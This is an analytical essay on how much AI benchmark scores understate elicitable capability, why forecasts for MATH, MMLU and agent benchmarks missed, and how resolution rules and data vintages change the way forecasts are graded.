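In published research, the gap between the tested set-up and the best available one is often much larger than at a specialist evaluator. Gringras and Salahshoor audited this in *Frontier Lag*, which first appeared in May 2026. They searched a database of scholarly work for 2022 to early 2026 and found 112,303 candidate records, of which they kept 18,574 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning or other applied fields. For 12,668 of these, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare the best model the paper tested with the best one publicly available at the time. The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150.

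The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the frontier, a gap about a third larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag grew by about 4 points a year. Gringras and Salahshoor attribute the lag partly to models aging while researchers write, and partly to researchers testing lower-tier models, such as GPT-4o-mini when GPT-4o is available.

The size of the lag is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text stated their test dates, and the auditors estimated the rest. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median lag was 3.52 points. The estimated dates may explain part of the larger figure, although researchers who state dates may also be more careful in other ways. The direction of the result is the same in both groups.

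These figures describe only which model a paper tested, and that model's elicitation gap is additional. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how shortfalls could compound. If a test falls short in nine respects, such as tools, reasoning mode and prompt, and each leaves 95% of what the best set-up would achieve, together they leave 63%. At 90% each, they leave 39%. This calculation is only a sketch. As they point out, it assumes the shortfalls are independent, but a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another.

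The auditors estimate that about 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. A negative finding stated this way overgeneralizes from one method to all methods and from one model to all models. The auditors did not re-run any of the tests, so they cannot say whether the conclusions would change, and they stress that a conclusion drawn from a model behind the frontier is not necessarily false.

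### Whether the gap is shrinking

Some AI safety researchers argue that nobody has fully elicited the capabilities of any recent model. On this view, the last models to be explored thoroughly were ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, and the BERT family of language models from 2018, because thousands of researchers spent years trying to get them to do different things. Developers now replace a base model in a little under a year and a flagship version within months, so it is rarely worth continuing to work on an old one. The tasks people care about change too, from chat in 2023 and 2024 to coding agents in 2025 and 2026.

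Suppose someone claims that a strong team could get today's best models to automate 95% of AI research tasks, given four years and a tenth of the compute used for pre-training. Most people would call this false, but no experiment has tested it. Extrapolating from existing trends is a reasonable way to estimate the answer, but those trends come from models that had months of elicitation, not years, so they are a poor guide to what four years would add.

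The opposing case is that once an elicitation method works widely, developers now train the model to use it, which leaves outsiders less to find. METR's GPT-4 experiment fits this, since OpenAI's training added 25 points and METR's own work added 8. Later results on prompting also fit. An instruction to reason step by step did not help the eight reasoning models in Ku's law-exam tests, and o1-preview without special prompts largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt.

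The evidence from agents points the other way. In Starace's tests on the harder GAIA questions, a better harness helped Claude Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, more than the other two, once runs hit by a software fault are excluded. However, all the models ran with reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer and stronger model, gained about 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a harness that handled its memory differently. These gaps come from harnesses and token budgets, which mattered little when a model's whole answer was one number.

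Defining capability at cost *c* helps reconcile the two sides. For short questions and a budget of a few calls, developers have trained models to do by default most of what users once had to elicit, and the remaining gap is probably a few points. For long agent tasks, the gap has recently been 20 points or more at costs an ordinary developer can afford. Nobody has measured the gap for a budget of years of work by a large team. Anyone forecasting what a particular model can do should state which of these budgets they assume.

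## Forecasts for MATH and MMLU, and why they were too low

In August 2021 the best published score on MATH was 6.9%. That month Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, which had helped to create MATH and MMLU, opened a contest to forecast progress on four benchmarks. The group ran it on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to the accuracy of their probabilities. Some 60 to 70 people gave probability distributions for the best score on each benchmark on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Prizes totaled $5,000 per benchmark across the four dates.

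| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

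The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges that should contain the result nine times out of ten. But the forecasters overestimated progress in resisting attacks that use altered images. Steinhardt found that worrying because this resistance is a safety property and was improving more slowly than the models' skills.

Google published the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed, which Steinhardt heard was a coincidence. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best published score would have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high. Both the size and the direction of the error therefore depended on when one laboratory published. The later forecasts don't have this problem. The contest predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even those figures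 bold. The 50.3% result came within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early.

### What the 50.3% consists of

Minerva, the version of PaLM that Google trained further on technical text, achieved the score. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) describes the model. Each of the three Minerva models saw four problems with worked solutions and could write up to 512 tokens. The researchers scored each model on a single answer and on a majority vote. The vote used 64 samples for the largest model and 256 for the other two.

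| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The new record is 43.4 points above the old one of 6.9%. In the bottom row, PaLM with worked examples accounts for 1.9 of those points, the further training for 24.8 and the vote for 16.7.

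This split makes the vote look more important than it would have been without the training. The paper gives no majority-vote score for ordinary PaLM on MATH, but voting multiplied Minerva's scores by between 1.5 (the largest model) and 1.8 (the smallest). The same factors would lift the largest PaLM from 8.8% to between 13% and 16%. On that estimate, voting would have added only 4 to 7 points before the further training, and the training accounts for about four fifths of the jump.

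On GSM8K, unlike on MATH, voting added more than further training did. The largest PaLM scored 56.5% with written steps. The further training that produced Minerva raised this by 2.3 points, and voting added another 19.7, bringing the score to 78.5%. PaLM had already reached 74.4% with voting and no further training. It seems to have had most of the skills that grade-school word problems require, and better elicitation was enough to show them. Competition problems also require theorems and notation, and PaLM had probably seen too little of either.

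Minerva's further training seems too extensive to count as elicitation, which can include light fine-tuning. The largest Minerva trained on 26 billion tokens, about 3% of the 780 billion in PaLM's original training, while the limit for light fine-tuning is usually 1%. (Davidson and colleagues' figure of a tenth is closer to the share for the 62-billion-parameter model, which trained on 109 billion tokens.) The run also took 29 days on a large cluster. The choice of text mattered more than fine-tuning itself. When Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest PaLM on MATH's own training problems, its score rose from 1.5% to 5.6% at best, while training on technical text raised it to 14.1%. It seems unlikely that a better prompt or light fine-tuning could have raised PaLM's score to 50.3%.

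Under the same conditions, OpenAI's davinci-002, the newest public version of GPT-3 at the time, scored 19.1% with one answer per problem. The original GPT-3 had scored 5.2% in 2021, when its answers were limited to 20 tokens. Part of the gain came from writing out the steps and part from training OpenAI had done in between, but nobody has separated the two. If voting had helped davinci-002 by the same factors as it helped Minerva, davinci-002 would have reached roughly 29% to 34%.

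How much of the forecast error reflected latent capability therefore depends on the model. PaLM with a vote would have scored at or slightly above the contest's 12.7%, which accounts for almost none of the 37.6-point error. With davinci-002, a good prompt alone would have beaten the forecast by 6 points, and a prompt plus a vote might have covered about half of the error. The rest required a new model. The latent share was probably smaller still for the models that existed when the forecasters made their predictions in summer 2021, because davinci-002 came later.

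The 50.3% score looks sound. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the mathematical web pages in the training data for the 100 problems on which the 62-billion-parameter model's votes agreed most, and found none of them. Changing the wording or numbers in 20 problems did not consistently lower accuracy. They also read a sample of that model's correct answers and estimated that 8% rested on faulty reasoning. A more tolerant grading program, which accepts equivalent forms of an answer, added only about a point.

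The error on MMLU is easier to explain. Chinchilla set the record with five examples in the prompt and no written steps, so its lead came from better training. But existing models had some capability that the record did not reflect. Minerva scored 75.0% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects of MMLU's 57, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Steinhardt calculated that using the better model for each subject group would have given 74.2% overall, 6.7 points above the record, with no further training.

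### Other explanations

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions, which may have made their intervals too narrow. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, published his predictions and complained about the limit. He thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. On MATH he hadn't reached the limit, and he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile anyway.

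The prizes were small, about $20 per person for each benchmark and date, so people may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, around $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, made with a tool that allowed any distribution. Minerva's score of 50.3%, reached four years before that date, was at about the 75th percentile of the forecast. The interface and the small prizes therefore can't explain much of the MATH error.

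The shortage of earlier results explains more. In mid-2021 forecasters had a fine-tuned GPT-2 and a GPT-3 that could not write out its work, and both scored under 7% on MATH. Those two scores were a poor basis for projecting a trend. A better guide would have been how scores on other new benchmarks changed once people began to work on them. On LAMBADA, which asks a model for the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. Forecasters who started from cases like that would have given much wider ranges.

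Forecasters also seem to have underestimated how much effort a laboratory would put into MATH. The record-holder in 2021 had 1.5 billion parameters, and the model that replaced it had 360 times as many. When Steinhardt's group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. It is hard to be sure what the contest's participants thought, because they were competing for a fixed pool of prizes and had good reason to keep their arguments private.

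This kind of effort can go into a forecast explicitly. In July 2022, Steinhardt guessed that large projects aimed at mathematics would appear at a rate of about 1.1 a year. If they arrive independently at that average rate, the chance of *k* projects in a year is

*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−1.1) × 1.1^*k* / *k*!

which gives 33% for none, 37% for one and 30% for two or more. A forecast for June 2022 built this way would have had one peak near 7%, for the case in which nobody tried, and another much higher up. Lifland said he would have given more weight to high scores had Hypermind let him combine several curves.

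### The second year

A year later the record stood at 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared these results with forecasts from the summer of 2022, including his own. The MATH result was at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's updated forecast contained the MATH result but was far too low on MMLU, with a July 2022 median of 72.5%.

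Minerva's results were useful evidence of how much ability was still latent. The 62-billion model had the right answer among its 256 samples on 84.5% of MATH problems, or more than 68% after Lewkowycz and colleagues discounted lucky hits, but its majority vote scored only 43.4%. A large part of the next gain could therefore come from getting the model to produce those correct answers more often, or from choosing better among its samples.

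The new MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned. Steinhardt guessed how to split the gain over Minerva, and counted it as 18 points although the two scores differ by 19.3.

| Source of the gain | Steinhardt's guess |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning GPT-4 on its own correct step-by-step solutions | 8 points |
| A larger model | 5 points |
| A better balance between model size and training text | 4 points |
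| More training data | 2 points |
| Less mathematical text in the fine-tuning | −1 point |

OpenAI intended the first step only to teach the model a tidy format, with each step of a solution on its own line. Because it taught the model nothing that it could not already write, it counts as elicitation, which on this guess supplied a little under half of the gain. The guess relies on an earlier experiment in which a similar method raised a GSM8K score from 74% to 82%. OpenAI also had a verifier that added about 10 points more, but it did not count because it was trained on data that the question's rules excluded.

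Elicitation doesn't explain why Hypermind's MMLU forecast was too low. The 86.4% was GPT-4's score at release, and the better prompts that raised it to 90% came after the question had closed. Secrecy may have contributed. One forecaster stayed out of the question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. He also suspected that uninformed forecasters predicted scores closer to the current record because Hypermind displayed it.

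### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and ran between June and October 2022. Some participants were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities that each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

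| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Any one of these could be bad luck. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500. But fast progress in general would make all four more likely together, so the real odds were less extreme, though the ratio still favours the experts.

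Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their low forecasts for MATH and MMLU therefore didn't come from a general tendency to expect little from technology. The two groups had nearly the same accuracy across all questions. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than simple rules such as predicting no change or a continued trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

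Some of the error on MATH came from forecasters not knowing about a published result. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their having missed Minerva, a paper that had come out close to the deadline. Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*, later resolved at 94.8%, almost 43 points above what Hypermind's forecasters had expected for mid-2025.

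Better elicitation of the models of 2022 can't explain results like these. Minerva's largest model used worked examples and a vote among 64 samples, and it still scored 44 points lower. The old methods contributed less directly. Developers trained later models to use them by default, and each gain became the next model's starting point. A forecaster who saw chain-of-thought prompting as a one-off correction to old scores would have missed this effect.

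### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters in the 2025 AI Digest survey knew that earlier forecasts for MATH had been too low. The 421 respondents mostly had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
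|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering, expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were now too high for some benchmarks and too low for others, and two of the five were almost exact. On average, the 80% intervals contained the result about 81% of the time, though only 130 to 150 people gave usable intervals for each benchmark.

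The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored about 24% by the company's own measurement. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The 40% in the table combines both groups. The 24% starting point was also unreliable, because o3 scored no higher than 18.7% in Epoch AI's own tests.

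Elicitation could account for part of both underestimates. On Cybench, agents solve more tasks with a larger token budget, so forecasters who extrapolated from scores at small budgets would have started too low. But their written explanations suggest other causes. Many thought the benchmark was hard and did not extend the existing trend, and many expected companies not to publicize high scores on a test of hacking. On OSWorld, pessimists expected models to struggle with reading the screen. Later it became clear that agents can do much of the benchmark without the graphical interface, and this change of method is the best candidate here for a latent capability.

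The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the best single system solved only 80.9% of the problems. The forecast was close to the 87% of problems that at least one of the models tested by Epoch AI had solved, but no single model solved all of those.

The survey's worst miss was on revenue. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% intervals contained it. The forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date for OpenAI. But even from the correct baseline of about $6.4 billion, the yearly doubling or tripling that many respondents assumed would have led to a forecast of at most about $19 billion.

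Forecasts of time horizons have also been too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster wrote that by early March, her mid-January prediction of the longest software tasks models would complete by the end of the year was clearly too conservative. Time horizons rise with new models and with larger token budgets, so either could explain a miss of this kind.

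## Resolving and scoring forecasts when an old model's score rises

Before anyone can grade a forecast, someone has to decide the question's outcome using its resolution rule. Most benchmark questions ask about the best score by some date, which is simple if every model has one score. But GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023 and 90.1% that December, after Microsoft had worked on the prompts. A question about whether models of that period could reach 90% can therefore resolve either way, depending on a few words in its resolution rule.

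### What the terms need to fix

The author of a benchmark question has six things to settle, and each has changed a result in practice.

| To settle | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|
| Which model or system counts | Microsoft's 90.1% seems to come from a November 2023 version of GPT-4, not the one OpenAI released in March |
| Release date or result date | GPT-4 passed 90% on MMLU nine months after its release |
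| Tools | The best MATH score by June 2023 was 69.6%, but GPT-4 with a code interpreter reached 84.3% that August |
| Attempts and cost | OpenAI's codex-1 reached 83.86% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 with eight attempts per problem, above the 80.9% that the AI Digest survey counted as the best score at the end of the year |
| Who runs the test | o3 scored about 24% on FrontierMath by OpenAI's measurement and at most 18.7% by Epoch AI's |
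| Version of the test set | OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 |

The Metaculus question on MATH did not ban calculators, so when the 84.3% appeared, a reader asked whether it would count. One of the people behind the benchmark replied that it would not. Many competition problems become much easier when a solver can try 1,000 possible answers by computer, so the score would mostly reflect the model's ability to write a short script. The same person did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on allow them. This position is sensible, but it had been written down only in an early 2022 comment under Barnett's older question, where forecasters on the newer one had little reason to look.

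### Three real questions

Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* copies its terms from the 2021 Hypermind contest. They count the "highest performance achieved on MMLU by June 30" of each year by any model not trained specifically on MMLU data. An unreleased model counts if a paper or an official announcement reports its score. A public leaderboard settles doubtful cases.

The terms set a deadline for when a score must be "achieved" but not for when it must be reported, so a score that a laboratory reached in June and published in September might count. This worry is realistic, because one forecaster knew GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did. The terms also don't limit prompts, samples, tools or cost. If Microsoft had published its 90.1% by 30 June, using about 31 calls per question would not have disqualified it.

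The AI Digest surveys have much more detailed resolution terms, which Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions, has copied into its own markets. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* covers the machine-learning engineering test RE-Bench. It allows any tools, harness or other elicitation as long as the computation costs no more than the wages of a person doing the same task equally well. It also allows pass@*k* (the best of *k* graded outputs), because the human experts could see their scores while they worked.

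The question was about the original seven tasks, but it was settled by Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 on five of them, which even these terms did not cover. Epoch AI lists an estimated maximum score for each task. These maxima average 1.82 across all seven tasks, and between 1.54 and 2.03 across five, depending on which two are missing. Epoch AI also thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten 1.13 if tested.

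The 2026 survey has a question on how fast METR's time horizons double, which Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* reproduces. This question is the only one of the three with an explicit rule for late results. If a model is released in 2026 but tested after year-end, "the resolver may include it at their discretion", provided the late test gave no unfair advantage. For example, the harness should have been available within 2026.

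| | MMLU (Hypermind, Metaculus) | RE-Bench (2025 survey) | METR doubling time (2026 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Performance by 30 June | Performance by 31 December | Release in 2026, later tests at the resolver's discretion |
| Harness and tools | No terms | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pass@*k* | No terms | Allowed | Barred |
| Cost | No terms | Up to human wages | Up to human wages |
| Who decides | A leaderboard, in case of doubt | AI Digest | Eli Lifland |
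| Test version | No terms | The original seven tasks | METR's newest suite, if comparable |

An AI rarely solves every task, so the cost limit depends on how many it solves. If the AI solves *N*% of the tasks, the limit is what a person would charge for the cheapest *N*%, plus the highest charge in that group for each task the AI did not solve. Suppose a person would charge $50, $100, $200, $400 and $2,000 for five tasks, and the AI solves three. The three cheapest total $350 and the two failures add $200 each, so the AI may use up to $750 of computation in total.

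Discretion in resolving questions also makes forecasting harder, because forecasters have to predict the resolver's decisions as well as the models' performance. Lifland resolved the 2025 questions and chose the scoring method. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

A question that relies on one evaluator can also fail to resolve. METR had few tasks longer than eight hours, and in a rough poll its staff gave about a 60% chance that a question about its horizons at the end of 2026 would resolve clearly. Cotra allowed for this in her forecasts for 2026, published on Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest 50% horizon was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, though perhaps about 40 hours in reality.

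### One question under three rules

Suppose a forecasting site had asked in 2022, "Will a model released by 30 June 2023 reach 90% on MMLU?", and a forecaster had answered 20%. The site could have chosen among three rules:

- **Rule A, the deadline rule**, counts only results published by 30 June 2023.
- **Rule B, the open-ended rule**, counts any later result for a model released by that date.
- **Rule C, the window rule**, also counts later results for those models, but only for a fixed period.

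The Brier score grades the forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A 20% forecast scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the answer is no and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is yes.

Microsoft published the 90.1% on 12 December 2023, 165 days after the deadline. The table treats its model as the GPT-4 of March.

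| Rule | Best score that counts | Outcome | Brier score of the 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, deadline | 86.4% | No | 0.04 |
| B, open-ended | 90.1% | Yes | 0.64 |
| C, window of three months | 86.4% | No | 0.04 |
| C, window of six months | 90.1% | Yes | 0.64 |

Microsoft's result came 18 days before the six-month window closed, so a five-month window would have excluded it. Any window is arbitrary in this way, but forecasters at least know its length when they answer.

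The assumption about the model is less certain than the table suggests, because Microsoft probably used the November version of GPT-4. If the terms require weights that existed on 30 June, the 90.1% doesn't count, and the answer is no under every rule until somebody repeats the work on the March version. If the terms only require a model called GPT-4, an update made after the deadline can settle a question about models released before it. Rules B and C therefore need to name a version, but a question about results published by a deadline does not.

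The score also passed the threshold by only 0.1 points, or about 15 questions, and chance alone moves a score on a test of this size by about a quarter of a point. A repeat of the experiment might therefore reverse the result, which would change a forecaster's Brier score by a factor of 16. The choice of rules matters less when a question asks for the score itself instead of whether it passes a threshold. The rules then give 86.4% or 90.1%, and a forecaster who said 88% is about equally wrong under both.

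#### Stating a probability for each rule

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people do best on average by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of yes is *p*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²

which is lowest at *f* = *p*. This holds only if *p* is the chance of yes under the rule that the site will apply. Suppose she gives 10% to a published score of 90% by the deadline. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will make a serious attempt to raise an old model's score within six months, and a 50% chance that such an attempt would reach 90%. Her probability under the six-month window is then

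0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.37

The forecast is 10% under the deadline rule and 37% under the window rule. If a forecaster who was not told the rule says 20%, her forecast is hard to grade fairly, because she may have been answering either question or averaging the two.

A well-known bet between the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, depended on this sort of wording. They disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025, and Christiano put the probability at 8%. He gave his preferred test in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*: "An AI built before the IMO is able to get a gold". The word "able" makes this close to rule B, since a test held months after the contest could show that the AI had the ability. Requiring the AI to predate the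 contest also rules out leaked questions, and he argued that it avoids judgment calls about overfitting.

Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing at the end of 2025. Under that wording, Manifold traders discussed whether a model built after the contest could take the same exam, provided it had not seen the questions, and one of them thought this was fair. Allowing this would add about five months of model releases, which matters when developers replace their best models several times a year. Models won gold in 2025, as Cotra notes, so there was no need to go back and test older ones.

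### Why "no" stays provisional

Under rule B, one good result is enough for a yes, and a better method can later overturn a no. A yes can be overturned only if someone shows that the result was invalid, for instance because test questions had leaked into the training data or the model cheated. The AI Digest terms let the resolver adjust or disqualify contaminated scores.

Older questions therefore drift towards yes. Suppose 20 of 100 questions are at yes when they reach their deadlines, and each year one in ten of the remaining noes changes to yes. A forecaster who gave each question a 20% chance was calibrated at the deadline, meaning that her stated probability matched how often the events had occurred.

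| Years after the deadline | Questions at yes | Her average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 28 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 53 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 72 | 0.47 |

After two years, her score is no better than the 0.25 she would get by forecasting 50% every time, though neither her forecasts nor the models have changed.

The steady one-in-ten rate exaggerates the drift over long periods. Flips should become rarer because some models can't do the task with any method and people lose interest in old models. They will also be uneven across models. Microsoft had a reason to spend days on GPT-4's MMLU score, since Google had just claimed to beat it. Most models never get that kind of attention, so a no for an obscure model may last for decades.

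Without a cost limit, rule B has a worse defect, because almost any model can reach 100% on a multiple-choice test given unlimited samples and an answer key. The terms therefore have to cap the cost and forbid using the key.

### How the rule changes the verdict on past forecasters

The choice of resolution rule can change whether forecasters seem to have guessed too high or too low. The Metaculus crowd forecast the best MMLU and MATH scores for 30 June 2023, and the table compares the middle half of its distribution with two sets of results. The forecasts come from the Metaculus questions *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* and *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*.

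| Benchmark | Middle half of the forecast | Median | Best result by the deadline | Later result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.6% to 87.9% | 86.6% | 86.4% | 90.1% |
| MATH | 70.7% to 79.5% | 76.3% | 69.6% | 84.3%, with code |

Under the deadline rule, the crowd was almost exactly right on MMLU and somewhat too optimistic on MATH. If later results count, it was too pessimistic on both. The MMLU forecast deserves little credit either way, because the crowd had probably seen GPT-4's score in March and was mostly predicting that nobody would beat it in the next few months. The MATH comparison also depends on letting models use code, which the benchmark's makers would not allow.

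Each rule introduces a bias. The deadline rule scores forecasters on what laboratories published, so their record depends partly on when papers came out. It also hides latent capability, because when a later method raises scores, the gain appears in the results for later years and looks like progress by new models, even though some of it was available in the old ones. Forecasters who predicted what models could do, rather than what laboratories would publish, then look too optimistic.

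The open-ended rule has the opposite effect, which grows as the questions age. Suppose someone in 2026 compares forecasts about 2021 with forecasts about 2025, and both sets were equally accurate at their deadlines. In the example above, the older set would have 53 yeses after five years and the newer one 28 after one year. Forecasters would seem to have learned to expect faster progress even though they had learned nothing. A study of whether forecasters are improving needs to give all the questions the same amount of time, which the window rule does, though it still misses whatever people discover after the window closes.

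Growth questions are different because a revision can raise the starting point. A trader on Manifold noticed that METR's updated method had raised its figures for late 2025, which makes growth in 2026 look slower. If the best horizon rises from 4 hours 49 minutes, METR's original figure for Claude Opus 4.5, to 24 hours a year later, the doubling time is about 5.2 months. If METR then raises the starting figure by 20% and leaves the end unchanged, the doubling time becomes 5.8 months, and a different group of bettors wins. (The survey actually measures growth by fitting a line through every record-setting model of the preceding twelve months, so the real effect depends on which of them METR revises.) Better elicitation of an old model can therefore make a forecaster who expected fast growth look wrong, even though the old model was more capable than its original score indicated.

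### Vintages in economic data

Economists have long dealt with results that change after publication. A government's first estimate of quarterly growth relies on incomplete data, and statisticians revise it for years. Anyone grading a growth forecast has to choose between the first estimate and a revised one, and should say which they used.

To make such choices possible, Croushore and Stark, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, built a record of what the data looked like at each point in the past. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes it as a series of quarterly snapshots, called vintages, and lists forecast evaluation among its uses. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) explains that each vintage holds the figures an analyst would have had in the middle of that quarter, starting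 with 15 November 1965. For most variables, the history in each vintage goes back to 1947. An economist can compare what people believed in May 1966 about growth in 1965 with what they believed ten years later.

*Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* describes a common mistake that the data set helps prevent. Economists design a forecasting model with the latest revised data, test it on the past, and report that it beats the forecasts people made at the time. The comparison is unfair because the new model's designers know how the data turned out. The paper concludes that both sets of forecasts should use the data available when the original forecasters worked.

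A researcher who fits a trend to today's best-known benchmark scores for PaLM or GPT-4 is using figures that forecasters in 2022 lacked, and may conclude that the trend was obvious when they could not have seen it. Preventing this mistake takes little more than a table in which each row gives a model version, test version, method, cost of the method, score and publication date. A better result for an old model goes in a new row and the earlier rows stay unchanged, so anyone can reconstruct the scores as they stood on a given day.

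Benchmark results already get revised, mostly without a record of the different versions. The AI Digest survey's result for OSWorld was 66.3% when Epoch AI first wrote about it, and a later edit changed it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled the error from about 6 points to about 13. Epoch AI also warns that OSWorld scores are hard to compare over time, because the maintainers keep changing the tasks and a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data.

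Forecasts also need to record the date of the data the forecaster could see. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when METR's best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos to its chart. People who answered before that day could see a different vintage of the chart from people who answered after it, so pooling their answers mixes the two.

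The analogy with economic data is limited. One agency revises economic data on a known schedule, and the revisions go in both directions, whereas old benchmark scores change when someone happens to retest the model, and mostly upwards. Economists can expect a quarter's growth figure to be fairly settled after three years, but a benchmark score may still be unsettled by then because nobody has run new tests.

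### Forecasts for weak and strong elicitation

Forecasters can also deal with elicitation in the forecast itself, by stating what they expect under each of several conditions. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, did this for three agent benchmarks. They worked in two steps from a model's release date *x* to its benchmark score *y*. The intermediate quantity *z* is the model's Chatbot Arena rating:

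*z* = *cx* + *d*

*y* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*ez* + *f*)))

The straight line describes how the highest rating rises over time, so it was fitted only to models that set a record on release. The S-shaped curve, which converts ratings into scores, was fitted to all models. Forecasts were made by extending the line to the chosen date and converting the rating into a score.

They had first compared six routes on 38 models and six older benchmarks, fitting each route to earlier models and predicting later ones. The route through Arena ratings had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates. A route through a summary of several benchmarks did slightly better, at 8.2, but they lacked those scores for many leading models. The tests were lenient, partly because some of the prediction periods lasted only two months. They also used data that wasn't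 available at the time, since the older scores come from a leaderboard that dates from 2024 and models released before then were measured later.

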